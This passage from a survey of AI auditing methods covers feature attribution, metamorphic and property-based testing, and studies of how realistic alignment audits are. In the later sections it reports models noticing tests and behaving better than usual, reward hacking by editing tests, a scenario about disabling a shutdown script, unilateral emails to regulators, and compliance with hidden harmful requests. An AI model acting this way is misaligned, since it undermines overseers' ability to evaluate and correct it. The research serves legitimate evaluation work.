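A patient without a scan can receive another patient's infarct this way. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this approach off-manifold, because the combined records lie away from the region (the manifold) that real data occupy. Their on-manifold alternative uses only records that match the revealed inputs:

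*v*<sub>on</sub>(*S*) = average of *f*(*x*′) over records *x*′ with *x*′<sub>S</sub> = *x*<sub>S</sub>.

Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000, then adjusted it until the off-manifold value for sex was zero. The adjusted network still made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. An auditor that trusted the zero would have reported that sex no longer mattered, although the decisions had hardly changed. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks. In a separate test on artificial data with known answers, between a quarter and two-thirds of the off-manifold explanations were wrong, depending on the amount of noise.

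On-manifold values are still not right for every purpose. Suppose a target returns the first of two inputs that are always equal, both 1 in half the records and both 0 in the rest. For a record with both inputs at 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The off-manifold method gives all 0.5 to the first input, which is the one the target uses. The on-manifold method gives 0.25 to each, because either input is enough to predict the output.

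*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also recommends forcing an input to a chosen value when debugging a model, and conditioning on the observed value when measuring how well an input predicts the output on real data. An agent should therefore use the off-manifold version to find which inputs the model reads, and the on-manifold version to test whether information about sex affects decisions. The on-manifold version requires an estimate of which inputs occur together. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) produces this estimate by filling in missing inputs from the nearest real records.

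Choosing a better version may not help the people who read the explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None made the reviewers more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident.

### Images and the generator's own habits

Nobody can write a formula that separates possible photographs from impossible ones. Image auditors rely instead on generators trained on real images. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, used generators that build each image from a short list of numbers, called a latent code. Ideally, each number controls something recognisable, such as the angle of a face. If *z*<sup>0</sup> is the code of a real image and *g* is the generator,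 a test of the *i*th property covers

*P*<sub>i</sub> = { *g*(*z*) : |*z*<sub>i</sub> − *z*<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup>| ≤ ε, with the rest of the code unchanged }.

The auditor can then check, for instance, whether an eyeglasses detector gives the same answer for every angle up to 30 degrees. The limit ε sets how far the images may depart from the original. In one study, human viewers could not distinguish generated images from real ones for changes of up to 62% of the original pixel values. However, an image can look real without being possible. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also worked with chest X-rays, and a layperson might accept an X-ray that a radiologist would reject.

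Newer agents, such as the vision agent SAIA that Li and colleagues built, get images by writing prompts for a text-to-image model. This lets SAIA test almost anything it can describe, but no ε limits how strange an image may be, and the generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. If the generator usually puts a blackboard behind a teacher, the agent may mistake the effect of the blackboard for the effect of something in its prompt.

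Researchers met this problem earlier in feature visualisation, which creates an image that strongly activates some part of a network. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) orders the methods by how strongly they push the image towards realism. Weaker methods use simple regularisers to discourage noise and other unnatural patterns. Stronger ones use learned priors, which are models of what real images look like. At the far end, the researcher picks real examples from a dataset. The article warns that a strong prior makes it hard to tell whether a pattern came from the network or from the prior.

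An auditor can use both generated images and photographs. Generated images let it change one thing at a time, which a collection of photographs rarely allows. It can then use photographs to confirm that an effect does not depend on the image generator. Li and colleagues did this for the pedestrian detector and found the large effect of crosswalks in real photographs too.

### Conversations that look like tests

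When the target is a chatbot or an AI agent, an input is a conversation, often with a system prompt, files and results from simulated tools. Implausible inputs cause an extra problem here because the target, unlike a stroke model, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a realism classifier to the open-source auditing tool Petri. The classifier is a language model instructed to check each message or tool result before the auditor sends it to the target. If one looks too implausible, the classifier flags it and returns it to the auditor for rewriting. This combines rejection with repair, but the limits of *P* come from a model's judgement instead of written rules. The classifier sometimes blocks too much or too little. Real deployment files can give an auditor more reliable examples to imitate.

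Anthropic separates two kinds of cue that could reveal to the target that it is being tested. Some come from the scenario itself, such as the target having unusual authority, sensitive information or conflicting goals. The classifier should leave these in, because Petri often needs them to provoke the behaviour it is testing for. Others come from the simulated environment, such as a user who acts unnaturally, tool results that contradict one another, or an obviously planted temptation. The classifier should remove these, although the boundary between the two kinds is not always clear.

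Anthropic also rewrote Petri's seed instructions, the short briefs from which the auditor develops each scenario. Vague briefs had led the auditor to invent unrealistic details, so the new ones supply more background, including specific names and places. To compare the two changes, Anthropic ran Petri on ten target models. On the Claude models, the rate at which targets stated that they were being tested fell by a median of 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new briefs alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative drops, so with both changes the targets still made such statements about half as often as before. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall as well but had no concrete evidence of how much.

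With both changes, the audits were more realistic, but several targets also took less drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and sat among ordinary material, so some targets overlooked or ignored them. Missing an opportunity does not show that a target would resist one, so an auditor should check that the target noticed the opportunity before counting the result as good behaviour.

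### Are implausible inputs worth testing anyway?

An audit limited to plausible inputs could miss the most serious faults. Accidents often start with a case that nobody expected, and attackers look for such cases on purpose. Anthropic advises people writing scenarios for Petri to begin with a wide range of ideas, plausible or not, including edge cases, situations unlike the training data, and behaviours that may matter only in more capable models.

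This is a good reason to keep *P* wide, but it should include only rare inputs that are possible. A 35-year-old stroke patient and a married student belong in *P*, however rare they are, but a patient coded as both drowsy and unconscious does not, because the coding does not allow both. How often a case occurs affects how much harm a fault would do, but the agent should look for the fault even when the case is rare.

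Impossible records can still reach a model through a typing error or a faulty data link. If nothing blocks them, they could occur where the target is used, so they belong in *P* after all. For these records, however, the system is required to refuse the input, not produce a sensible risk estimate. *TabularBench* assumes that a monitoring system quarantines inputs that break the rules. An auditor can test that assumption by sending a bad record to the whole deployed system instead of to the model alone.

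The agent can also explore outside *P* as long as it does not report what it sees there as a fault. An impossible profile may be a quick way to isolate the effect of one input in a complicated network. If atrial fibrillation appears to lower the risk for such a profile, the agent should look for two possible patients, alike except for their heart rhythm, who show the same reversal, and report a fault only if it finds them.

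## How can relations that must hold be turned into tests?

Suppose a model gives a stroke patient a 12% risk of death. If the patient dies, the model may still be right, since a 12% risk means that about 12 in 100 such patients die. A physician could reject 0.1% or 90% as absurd, but probably couldn't say whether 12% is better than 9%. Software engineers call this difficulty in checking outputs the oracle problem. An oracle is anything that can mark an output right or wrong. Many programs have none, or only an expert who has to judge each output by hand.

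Two outputs are often easier to judge than one. If the model estimates a 12% risk for a patient without atrial fibrillation and 9% for the same patient with it, a physician can tell that the model is wrong without knowing the true risk. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found a similar contradiction in GPT-4. GPT-4 had to decide whether one statement followed from another, and its answer changed when they paraphrased the input. A paraphrase should not change the answer, so at least one of the two answers was wrong.

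Cho and colleagues write this kind of rule as an implication:

*R*<sub>in</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>) ⇒ *R*<sub>out</sub>(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, *f*(*x*<sub>n</sub>)).

If the inputs satisfy one relation, *R*<sub>in</sub>, the outputs must satisfy another, *R*<sub>out</sub>. For the stroke model, *R*<sub>in</sub> is "*x*<sub>2</sub> is *x*<sub>1</sub> with atrial fibrillation added" and *R*<sub>out</sub> is *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) ≥ *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>). Engineers call this kind of requirement a metamorphic relation, and checking it is called metamorphic testing.

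The method cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong. For example, adding 1 to every patient's log-odds would overstate everyone's risk but leave every comparison between patients unchanged. Cho and colleagues applied 36 relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests, using inputs with known answers. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. In about 11%, the relation failed even though the original answer was right, probably because the model got the changed input wrong. An ordinary test on the original input would have missed those failures.

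### Four common forms

| Form | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | A new record number does not change a patient's risk |
| Monotonicity | *f*(*x* with more of a risk factor) ≥ *f*(*x*) | Atrial fibrillation does not lower the risk |
| Conservation or arithmetic identity | *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = 1 | The chances of death, disability and recovery add up to 1 |
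| Exact rule | if *C*(*x*), then *f*(*x*) = *d* | A radiotherapy request that breaks a dose limit goes to a specialist |

An exact rule determines the correct answer for a single input, so the expert who wrote it has already supplied the test oracle. The radiotherapy protocol that Nusrat and Nusrat ran as code consists of such rules. The other forms only constrain how outputs relate to one another.

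Different forms of relation detect different faults. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used ten planted faults to compare relations for testing neural networks that predict how a fluid flows around a cylinder. A conservation relation detected faults in the boundary conditions and the scaling of the data. A mirror symmetry detected faults in the physical inputs and in the connections between grid points. An invariance relation, which requires that renumbering the grid points not change the predicted flow, detected none of the ten. The design of these networks guarantees that invariance, so passing the test is no evidence of accurate predictions.

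### A monotonicity test, step by step

Take a small, invented model of death after a stroke:

*f*(*x*) = −3 + 0.05(age − 70) + 2*u* + 0.5*a* − 0.7*ua* − 0.6*t*.

The model's output is in log-odds. The input *u* is 1 if the patient is unconscious, *a* is 1 if the patient has atrial fibrillation, and *t* is 1 if the patient was taking a blood thinner before the stroke. The auditor cannot see the formula but can query the model. The auditor tests the relation that atrial fibrillation never lowers the risk.

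The auditor picks a plausible patient, queries the model with *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, and subtracts:

*d*(*x*) = *f*(*x* with *a* = 1) − *f*(*x* with *a* = 0).

The table shows the results for two patients aged 80 who were not taking a blood thinner.

| Patient | Without atrial fibrillation | With atrial fibrillation | *d*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | −2.5 (7.6%) | −2.0 (11.9%) | +0.5 |
| Unconscious | −0.5 (37.8%) | −0.7 (33.2%) | −0.2 |

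The second patient violates the relation. If 15% of patients are unconscious, the average effect is still 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.2, or about +0.4. The script that Liu and Yang wrote for their stroke study checks only averages, so it would pass this model. A patient-by-patient test would fail it for 15% of patients. The two tests check different claims, and the expert has to say which one they mean. An auditor that tries only a few patients might not notice the difference. If it draws 20 patients at random, there is about a 4% chance that none is unconscious.

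The auditor counts a violation only if *d*(*x*) < −τ, where τ is a tolerance chosen to suit how precisely the auditor can measure. Suppose the model displays risks as whole percentages. The unconscious patient's risks appear as 38% and 33%, a drop of 0.22 in log-odds. Rounding could account for about 0.04 of this, so a tolerance of 0.05 is enough here.

It is not enough for patients at low risk. A drop from 2.51% to 2.49% is less than 0.01 in log-odds, but the model would display it as a drop from 3% to 2%, which is 0.42. The auditor would raise a false alarm with τ = 0.05. Raising τ to 0.45 would prevent this but miss the real violation in the unconscious patient. The auditor should ask for more decimal places or set the tolerance separately for each patient.

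Li, Yang and colleagues use a relation as a test only if the tolerance exceeds the measurement error. In their fluid, as much should flow into each small region as flows out. But on their coarse grid, even the reference simulation appeared to break this rule, so they could not tell a real violation from measurement error. They did not use the relation as a test and checked only that the network did not do much worse than the simulation. The network's figures stayed within about 0.8% of the simulation's.

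Randomness is another source of measurement error when the target is a language model. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine times each. Only 28% failed on all ten runs, and 62% failed on more than half. An auditor should therefore repeat a failed test on a language model before reporting the failure.

The auditor must also decide what to hold fixed. Many people with atrial fibrillation take blood thinners, which lower the log-odds in this model by 0.6. If the auditor adds both, the alert patient's log-odds change by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. That looks like a violation, but the drop comes from the blood thinner, not from a fault in the model. Comparing real patients with and without atrial fibrillation could cause the same mistake. The auditor should hold the blood thinner fixed and change only the heart rhythm and any inputs that follow from it by definition.

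Consequences of the condition are harder to handle. Strokes caused by atrial fibrillation tend to be severe, so some patients are unconscious because of the condition. Going from alert without it to unconscious with it moves a patient from −2.5 to −0.7, a large rise. Physicians who say atrial fibrillation worsens the outlook may mean this overall effect, and may have no firm view about what the condition adds when a patient is already unconscious. In that case, the −0.2 in the table is a reason to ask them about it before calling it a fault.

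### From hand-written relations to agents

Metamorphic testing dates from 1998. Property-based testing, a similar method, became popular with QuickCheck, a tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes published in 2000 for the programming language Haskell. The programmer states a property that should hold for every input of a given kind, and the tool generates random inputs until one breaks the property. It then looks for the simplest input that still breaks it.

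A sorting function is the usual example. An ordinary test checks that the function turns [1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3], while a property-based test checks that no element of any output is larger than the next. A function that drops duplicates would still pass, so a second property requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought the approach to language models with a method and tool called CheckList. The user fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are three kinds of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers. Invariance tests make a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline. Directional tests make a change that should affect the output in a known way, and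 some allow a tolerance. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not raise its sentiment score by more than 0.1.

The 2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the location tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. A language model suggested words to fill in the sentences, but people still had to think of the relations.

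Language models later did that part too. *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models* (2024) used them to derive relations from written requirements and turn those relations into code, and practitioners at an industrial partner found the approach promising. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent do the whole job, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages.

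The agent reads a function's documentation and source code, and looks at how other code calls it. It proposes properties the function should have, for example that decoding an encoded message returns the original. Its instructions forbid properties that merely seem reasonable, so it needs evidence that the code is meant to have each one. It writes the tests and runs them. If one fails, it checks whether the input is realistic and whether the code is really meant to have the property. If the failure looks like a false alarm, the agent changes the test and tries again. Otherwise it writes a bug report.

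The agent produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting. The sample excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of reports, so these shares may be lower across all reports. Before discussing their scores, the reviewers agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the same language model ranked the reports, 18 of the top 21 were valid.

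One valid report concerned NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Samples from a Wald distribution must be positive, but NumPy sometimes returned negative ones. The agent identified this property correctly but suggested the wrong repair, which was to replace negative samples with zero or draw them again. The actual cause was a loss of precision in the calculation, which the researchers fixed.

Maaz and colleagues do not break down the invalid reports by cause, but they say one important problem is that the agent cannot tell a bug from a deliberate choice. For example, it expected a class called LookupDict to behave like an ordinary Python dictionary because of its name and because it builds on the dictionary class, but the maintainers never intended that.

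In another case, the agent tested a function that calculates the date of Easter and reported that some dates were not Sundays. Easter does fall on a Sunday, but the function returned dates in the Julian calendar, and the agent had looked up the weekday in the modern one. The agent also rejected an Orthodox Easter on 5 May as too late, although Orthodox Easter can fall in May. The researchers' later account, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, concludes that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only the code's maintainers can decide which property is correct.

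Those figures measure how many of the agent's reports were right, but not how many bugs it missed. To measure misses, *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Agents had to work out the relevant properties from the documentation. When the prompt asked for property-based tests, they found between 42% and 83% of the bugs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% with that prompt, but only 39% when the prompt just asked for a failing test, because it usually stopped after the first bug. Nearly all of the difference came from the instructions to use property-based tests and cover the whole specification. An auditor that has a list of required relations should therefore be told explicitly to test all of them.

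Many of the remaining misses occurred because the agent defined the set of plausible inputs too narrowly. In a sample of failures under the property-based prompt, 31% involved a filter that discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% involved a range that did not include them.

### Do experts accept the relations that agents propose?

The evidence on this is thin. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) asked experts to score relations for a self-parking car, five written by GPT-3.5 and five by GPT-4. The relations averaged 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5 for correctness, respectively. Both models are now old, but some of the weaknesses are still instructive. For example, one of GPT-4's relations was that the system should adapt its parking strategy and park safely if the car's size changes. No program could check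 that without a definition of "adapt". Zhang and colleagues' revised scoring rules require a definite statement about the outputs, without words such as "may" or "could".

In *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues (2026) had agents write relations for a simulated engine-oil cooler from its specification. One relation was that a higher engine load should eventually raise the oil temperature if the coolant's temperature and flow stay the same. A domain expert found the relations meaningful and consistent with the specification, but 25.9% of the resulting tests failed on a simulation that the researchers believed to be correct. The failure rate ranged from 8% to 47% across ten runs.

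They treat these failures as false alarms. In some, the output first moved in the expected direction but settled at a different value. In others, it settled outside the tolerance. The expert had approved correct statements, but the agents turned some of them into tests with the wrong timing or tolerance.

Relations written by people also produce false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The relation itself made no sense for the input in only one case. Most false alarms came from the way the program changed the input or compared the outputs. In one, a test of spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a model shouldn't be expected to recognise. In others, the comparison treated "son" and "successor" as contradictory descriptions of Charles II's relationship to Charles I.

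*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that validating relations may replace writing them as the bottleneck. The oil cooler example suggests that it isn't enough for an expert to approve a relation stated in a sentence. The expert should also see the exact test, with its tolerance and a few example pairs of inputs, and ideally its results on a target known to be sound.

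### What a proof adds

Tests can find violations but cannot show that there are none. If a model is small enough, an auditor can sometimes prove that there are none. In the stroke formula, atrial fibrillation changes the log-odds by 0.5 − 0.7*u*. If the coefficient of *u* were 0.3, the change would be at least +0.2 for every patient, including those the auditor never tried.

An auditor with only black-box access can get the same certainty by testing every combination of inputs, if the inputs are few and discrete. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, 524,288 pairs of patients differ only in atrial fibrillation, and a computer can test them all quickly. Age and blood pressure take too many values to test every combination.

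Neural networks need another technique. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write a requirement as

*F*(*x*, *y*) ≤ 0 for every input *x* in a stated range, where *y* = *f*(*x*).

A program passes the whole range through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest values that each unit could take. If the upper bound on *F* is 0 or less, the requirement holds throughout the range.

The bounds are often too loose to show whether the relation holds. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, one layer copies it into two units, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks each unit separately can only conclude that it lies between −1 and 1. So a failed proof doesn't show that the model violates the relation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reduce this problem by training the network to keep the bounds tight, but an auditor who receives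 a finished model can't do that. The method also needs white-box access. And the proof covers only the relation as written, so it could certify that a model's predicted risk always rises with blood pressure even though actual risk doesn't.

### What about exceptions?

Most of what experts know has exceptions. Atrial fibrillation usually worsens the outlook after a stroke, but a physician might not want to rule out every exception. An audit that fails a model over a single exception will produce many false alarms, while one that ignores exceptions may miss real faults. The auditor can avoid both problems by separating hard rules from soft ones and recording how strong each soft rule is and where it applies.

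A hard rule follows from a definition, arithmetic, a law of nature or an explicit policy, so a single clear violation is a fault. Some fields have many such rules. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that the relations used in testing usually come from guesswork, data or crowds, but that in optimization they can be proved mathematically. For example, if a delivery company relaxes a limit on its routes, its cheapest plan cannot become more expensive, because the old plan is still allowed. A planning model that breaks this rule contains a mistake.

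Medical relations are more often soft. For the stroke model, the two versions would be:

- Hard: *d*(*x*) ≥ −τ for every patient in *P*.
- Soft: *d*(*x*) ≥ −τ for at least a share *q* of the patients in *S*.

Here *S* is the scope, such as patients over 60 who arrive within 48 hours, and *q* is the strength. The stroke model satisfies the relation for 85% of patients, so it passes if *q* is 80% and fails if *q* is 90%. The auditor also needs to test enough patients to tell whether the model passes. If it finds violations for 15% of 200 patients, the true violation rate could be from about 10% to 20%.

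But the share alone can be misleading. With *q* at 80%, the stroke model passes although every unconscious patient violates the relation. Even when a model passes, an auditor should therefore check which patients are the exceptions. Violations scattered across all kinds of patients may be the ordinary exceptions that the expert allowed for. If they all fall in one group, there is either a medical reason or a fault, and the auditor can ask a physician a single question about that group.

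Hard rules also need a defined scope. The laws of physics imply that a mirror image of a flow is also a possible flow, but this works as a test only if the set-up is symmetrical. In the data that Li, Yang and colleagues used, the cylinder was 7.2 mm off centre, so they downgraded the symmetry from a strict test to a stress test. The network's errors were about four times as large as the mismatch in the grid would explain, but they could not rule out that the mismatch had amplified them. They then built an artificial grid that was exactly symmetrical, where the strict test applied, and six trained versions of the network failed all 18 tests. Such networks could still look accurate on an ordinary check, since the one they examined most closely had a median error of about 2% when it predicted the next step.

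The expert should set the strength and scope of each relation before the audit starts. Otherwise an agent that finds a violation can always narrow the relation until the violation disappears. Maaz and colleagues instructed their agent to filter its inputs after a suspected false alarm, which is sensible when the input could never occur. But the misses in *PBT-Bench* show that agents also filter out inputs that matter. An agent that proposes an exception during an audit should also report the original violation, so that a subject expert can decide whether the exception is real.

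## What does the agent gain from documents it can look up?

An expert who writes a constraint has to settle its exact meaning before the audit starts. But much of what specialists know is already in documents such as guidelines, protocols, reference databases and the configuration files of real systems. If an auditing agent can look these up as it works, nobody has to turn them into code first. However, the agent then has to find the right passage and interpret it correctly.

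Usually, someone collects the documents in a store and writes an index with a short description of each, so the agent doesn't have to read everything. The agent gets tools to search the store and open files, and it copies or adapts what it finds to write a test input or judge an output. For example, a hospital's real referral letters would help an agent write plausible inputs, and a treatment guideline would help it decide which outputs are wrong.

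### Real files for simulated coding jobs

In an ordinary audit with the open-source tool Petri, the auditor invents everything the target sees, including the system prompt, the tools, the files and the result of every command. A capable target may notice that these are made up. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor a directory of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Each category had a file of usage tips and an index that matched its contents to common audit situations. Two new tools let the auditor list and read the files, and two more helped it put them into the simulated environment.

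To find out whether this helped, Kissane and colleagues needed a measure of realism. Counting how often the target says it is being tested misses any suspicion it keeps to itself. Asking a model to rate one transcript's realism from 0 to 10 is also unreliable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently labelled some real sessions as tests. They therefore had a judge model read one audit transcript and one transcript from real use, and rank the two by realism. If *a* is the audit transcript and the judge compares it with *N* real ones, the realism win rate is

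*W*(*a*) = (number of pairs in which the judge ranks *a* as more realistic) / *N*.

A judge that could not tell audits from real use would give an average of about 50%, and one that always spotted the audit would give 0%.

The main experiment had five scenarios with ten audits each. In every scenario, a user asks the target to fix a bug so that a failing test passes, without changing the tests. The test includes a condition that no code can satisfy, so the target can either admit that it can't make the test pass or cheat by editing the test, which is called reward hacking. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge, and the real transcripts came from the first author's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

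Ordinary Petri had an average realism win rate of 4.6%. Using the real files raised the average to 32.8%, which was also higher than Petri with its realism classifier. System prompts and tool definitions without any codebases also improved the win rate substantially. The files seem to have helped by making transcripts look less artificial, since the judge's reasoning cited "too clean" transcripts much less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

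The directory suited these scenarios well. For the scenario about a plotting library, it even contained a real bug from one, Matplotlib. When Kissane and colleagues tried less relevant files, realism was only slightly worse. The auditor often found part of a codebase it could use, but it was more likely to ignore the directory and invent everything.

Real files did not make a far-fetched task look realistic. In another scenario, an older target, Sonnet 4, learns that a new model is about to replace it and has the permissions to disable the shutdown script. The realism win rate was near 0% even with the files. Rewriting the scenario around an ordinary machine-learning project raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the files to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Part of the problem is that strange situations look fake even when they are real. When the judge compared real transcripts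 with one another, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests.

The method also failed for ordinary chats. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real user messages to imitate in audits that tested for flattery, realism hardly improved. An auditor can copy a system prompt whole, but it has to write a new user message for each scenario, and its own style probably shows that the message isn't from a real user.

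The files made the coding audits more realistic but did not significantly change Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the error bars were wide. Perhaps these targets were not adjusting their behaviour to tests, or perhaps the audits were still too easy to recognise. A target might behave differently only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

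### Putting the target in its real software

Kissane and colleagues built on *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues recorded the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and used them to reconstruct its tools and how it manages a long session. Their auditor worked inside this fixed scaffold instead of making up its own tools.

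A target might suspect a test because the environment is unrealistic or because the task is unusual. To separate these two reasons, Souly and colleagues summarised the tasks in real coding sessions at AISI and had the auditor re-create those tasks in the scaffold. The environment was convincing for ordinary tasks. When models had to identify which of two transcripts was the test, most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

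Souly and colleagues also ran scenarios in which the target had a chance to sabotage AI safety research. Sonnet 4.5 judged the scaffold's transcripts less test-like than those from ordinary Petri 74% of the time. But the models could still tell these scenarios from real sessions, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion may do less harm to an audit, because a real task of the same kind would make the model just as suspicious. That argument gets weaker if such tasks become routine, since models would then have less reason to suspect the real ones.

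Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used a tool called DISH, which runs the target inside a real coding agent such as Claude Code. The coding agent supplies the system prompt, the tool definitions and the reminders that appear during a session, while the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results. In their coding scenarios, DISH produced more realistic audits than the directory of real files did.

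The other method, critique refinement, uses no documents and relies instead on what the target model has learned about real use. Before each step of the audit, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result. A second copy of the target criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. A copy of the target then compares the old and new versions and keeps the one it judges more realistic. In the main experiment, the auditor developed four drafts in parallel, each with two rounds of criticism, and the copy chose the best of the four.

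The table shows the realism win rate before and after each method, with the target model as judge.

| Target | Critique refinement (149 varied scenarios) | DISH (24 coding scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Of the DISH results, only those for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining the two methods gave the highest rate for every target in the coding scenarios, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

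Critique refinement can pull an audit away from its purpose, because the easiest way to make a suspicious scenario realistic is to drop the suspicious part. GPT-5.5's audits followed their instructions less closely after refinement, falling from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this drop to the critiques. GPT-5.5 took the audit's specific aim into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism persisted in scenarios where the auditor stayed on task.

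Critique refinement changed what the audits found, whereas the directory of real files did not. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for both Claude models and for Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary Petri audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. The auditor had provoked this with scenarios that combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody available to consult. The realistic audits never combined all three, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. By contrast, Sonnet 4.6 complied with harmful requests buried in routine work, although it had refused them when the auditor made them openly.

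The earlier findings about GPT-5.5 were false alarms only if that combination of circumstances couldn't occur in real use. If it could, the more realistic audits missed a real problem. Someone who knows how companies deploy these agents would have to judge this, because a model's sense of what looks realistic isn't enough.

When the auditor re-created 50 real coding tasks, neither method alone raised the win rate to 20% on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so these models picked out the copy more than 80% of the time. The older models in the AISI study were close to chance. The two studies used different sessions, which may explain some of the difference, but newer models are probably also better at spotting copies.

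### Reference works about the subject

An auditor needs documents about the target's subject to know what to test and which answers are wrong. System prompts and codebases make a test look real but don't provide this knowledge.

*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt, a tool for human testers called Weaver. The tester enters a topic, such as "online toxicity", and a language model lists related concepts using 25 kinds of relation taken from ConceptNet, a public knowledge base of everyday concepts. It might list "spreading misinformation" as one way of being toxic online. Weaver shows a small, varied selection of relevant concepts, and the tester can expand any of them. The concepts come from the model's weights, but once they are written down, a person can review and correct them.

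On four tasks, Weaver's lists covered about 91% of the concepts identified as worth testing in earlier documents or by human testers. About 81% of a sample of its links were valid, though the figure for pedestrian detection was only 74%. Weaver tended to miss combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries, although it usually listed both parts separately.

Yang and colleagues then asked 20 graduate students to test whether ChatGPT could recognise a text's stance on feminism or climate change. With Weaver, the students identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these covered 47.7% more distinct areas. But they found about 11 failing tests each, with or without it. Yang and colleagues expect longer sessions to favour Weaver, because the other testers would run out of ideas, but they did not test this. The lists also steered what students tested, and those who used Weaver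 rarely looked at women in science and engineering, a topic that others had thought of themselves.

A reference database can also help an auditor with white-box access work out what a model's internal activations represent. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then compared where each feature was active with where 433 biological concepts are labeled in Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein records. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons.

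Even so, these labels covered less than 20% of the features overall. For a sample of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Swiss-Prot records of proteins that activated the feature to different degrees, including text too loose to use as a label. Claude wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature, again using their records. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. Descriptions were almost as good for features that matched no label well, so the loose text was useful even where the formal labels fit poorly.

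Swiss-Prot was also missing some labels. One feature was strongly active on a series of proteins, and Swiss-Prot labeled all but one of them as having a short pattern called a Nudix box. A second database, InterPro, lists the pattern for that protein too. An agent that assumed Swiss-Prot was complete would have wrongly reported a model error, even though everything in Swiss-Prot about that protein could be accurate. Working out what a feature means physically also still relies heavily on expert analysis, according to *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibody fragments.

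### Instructions written by experts

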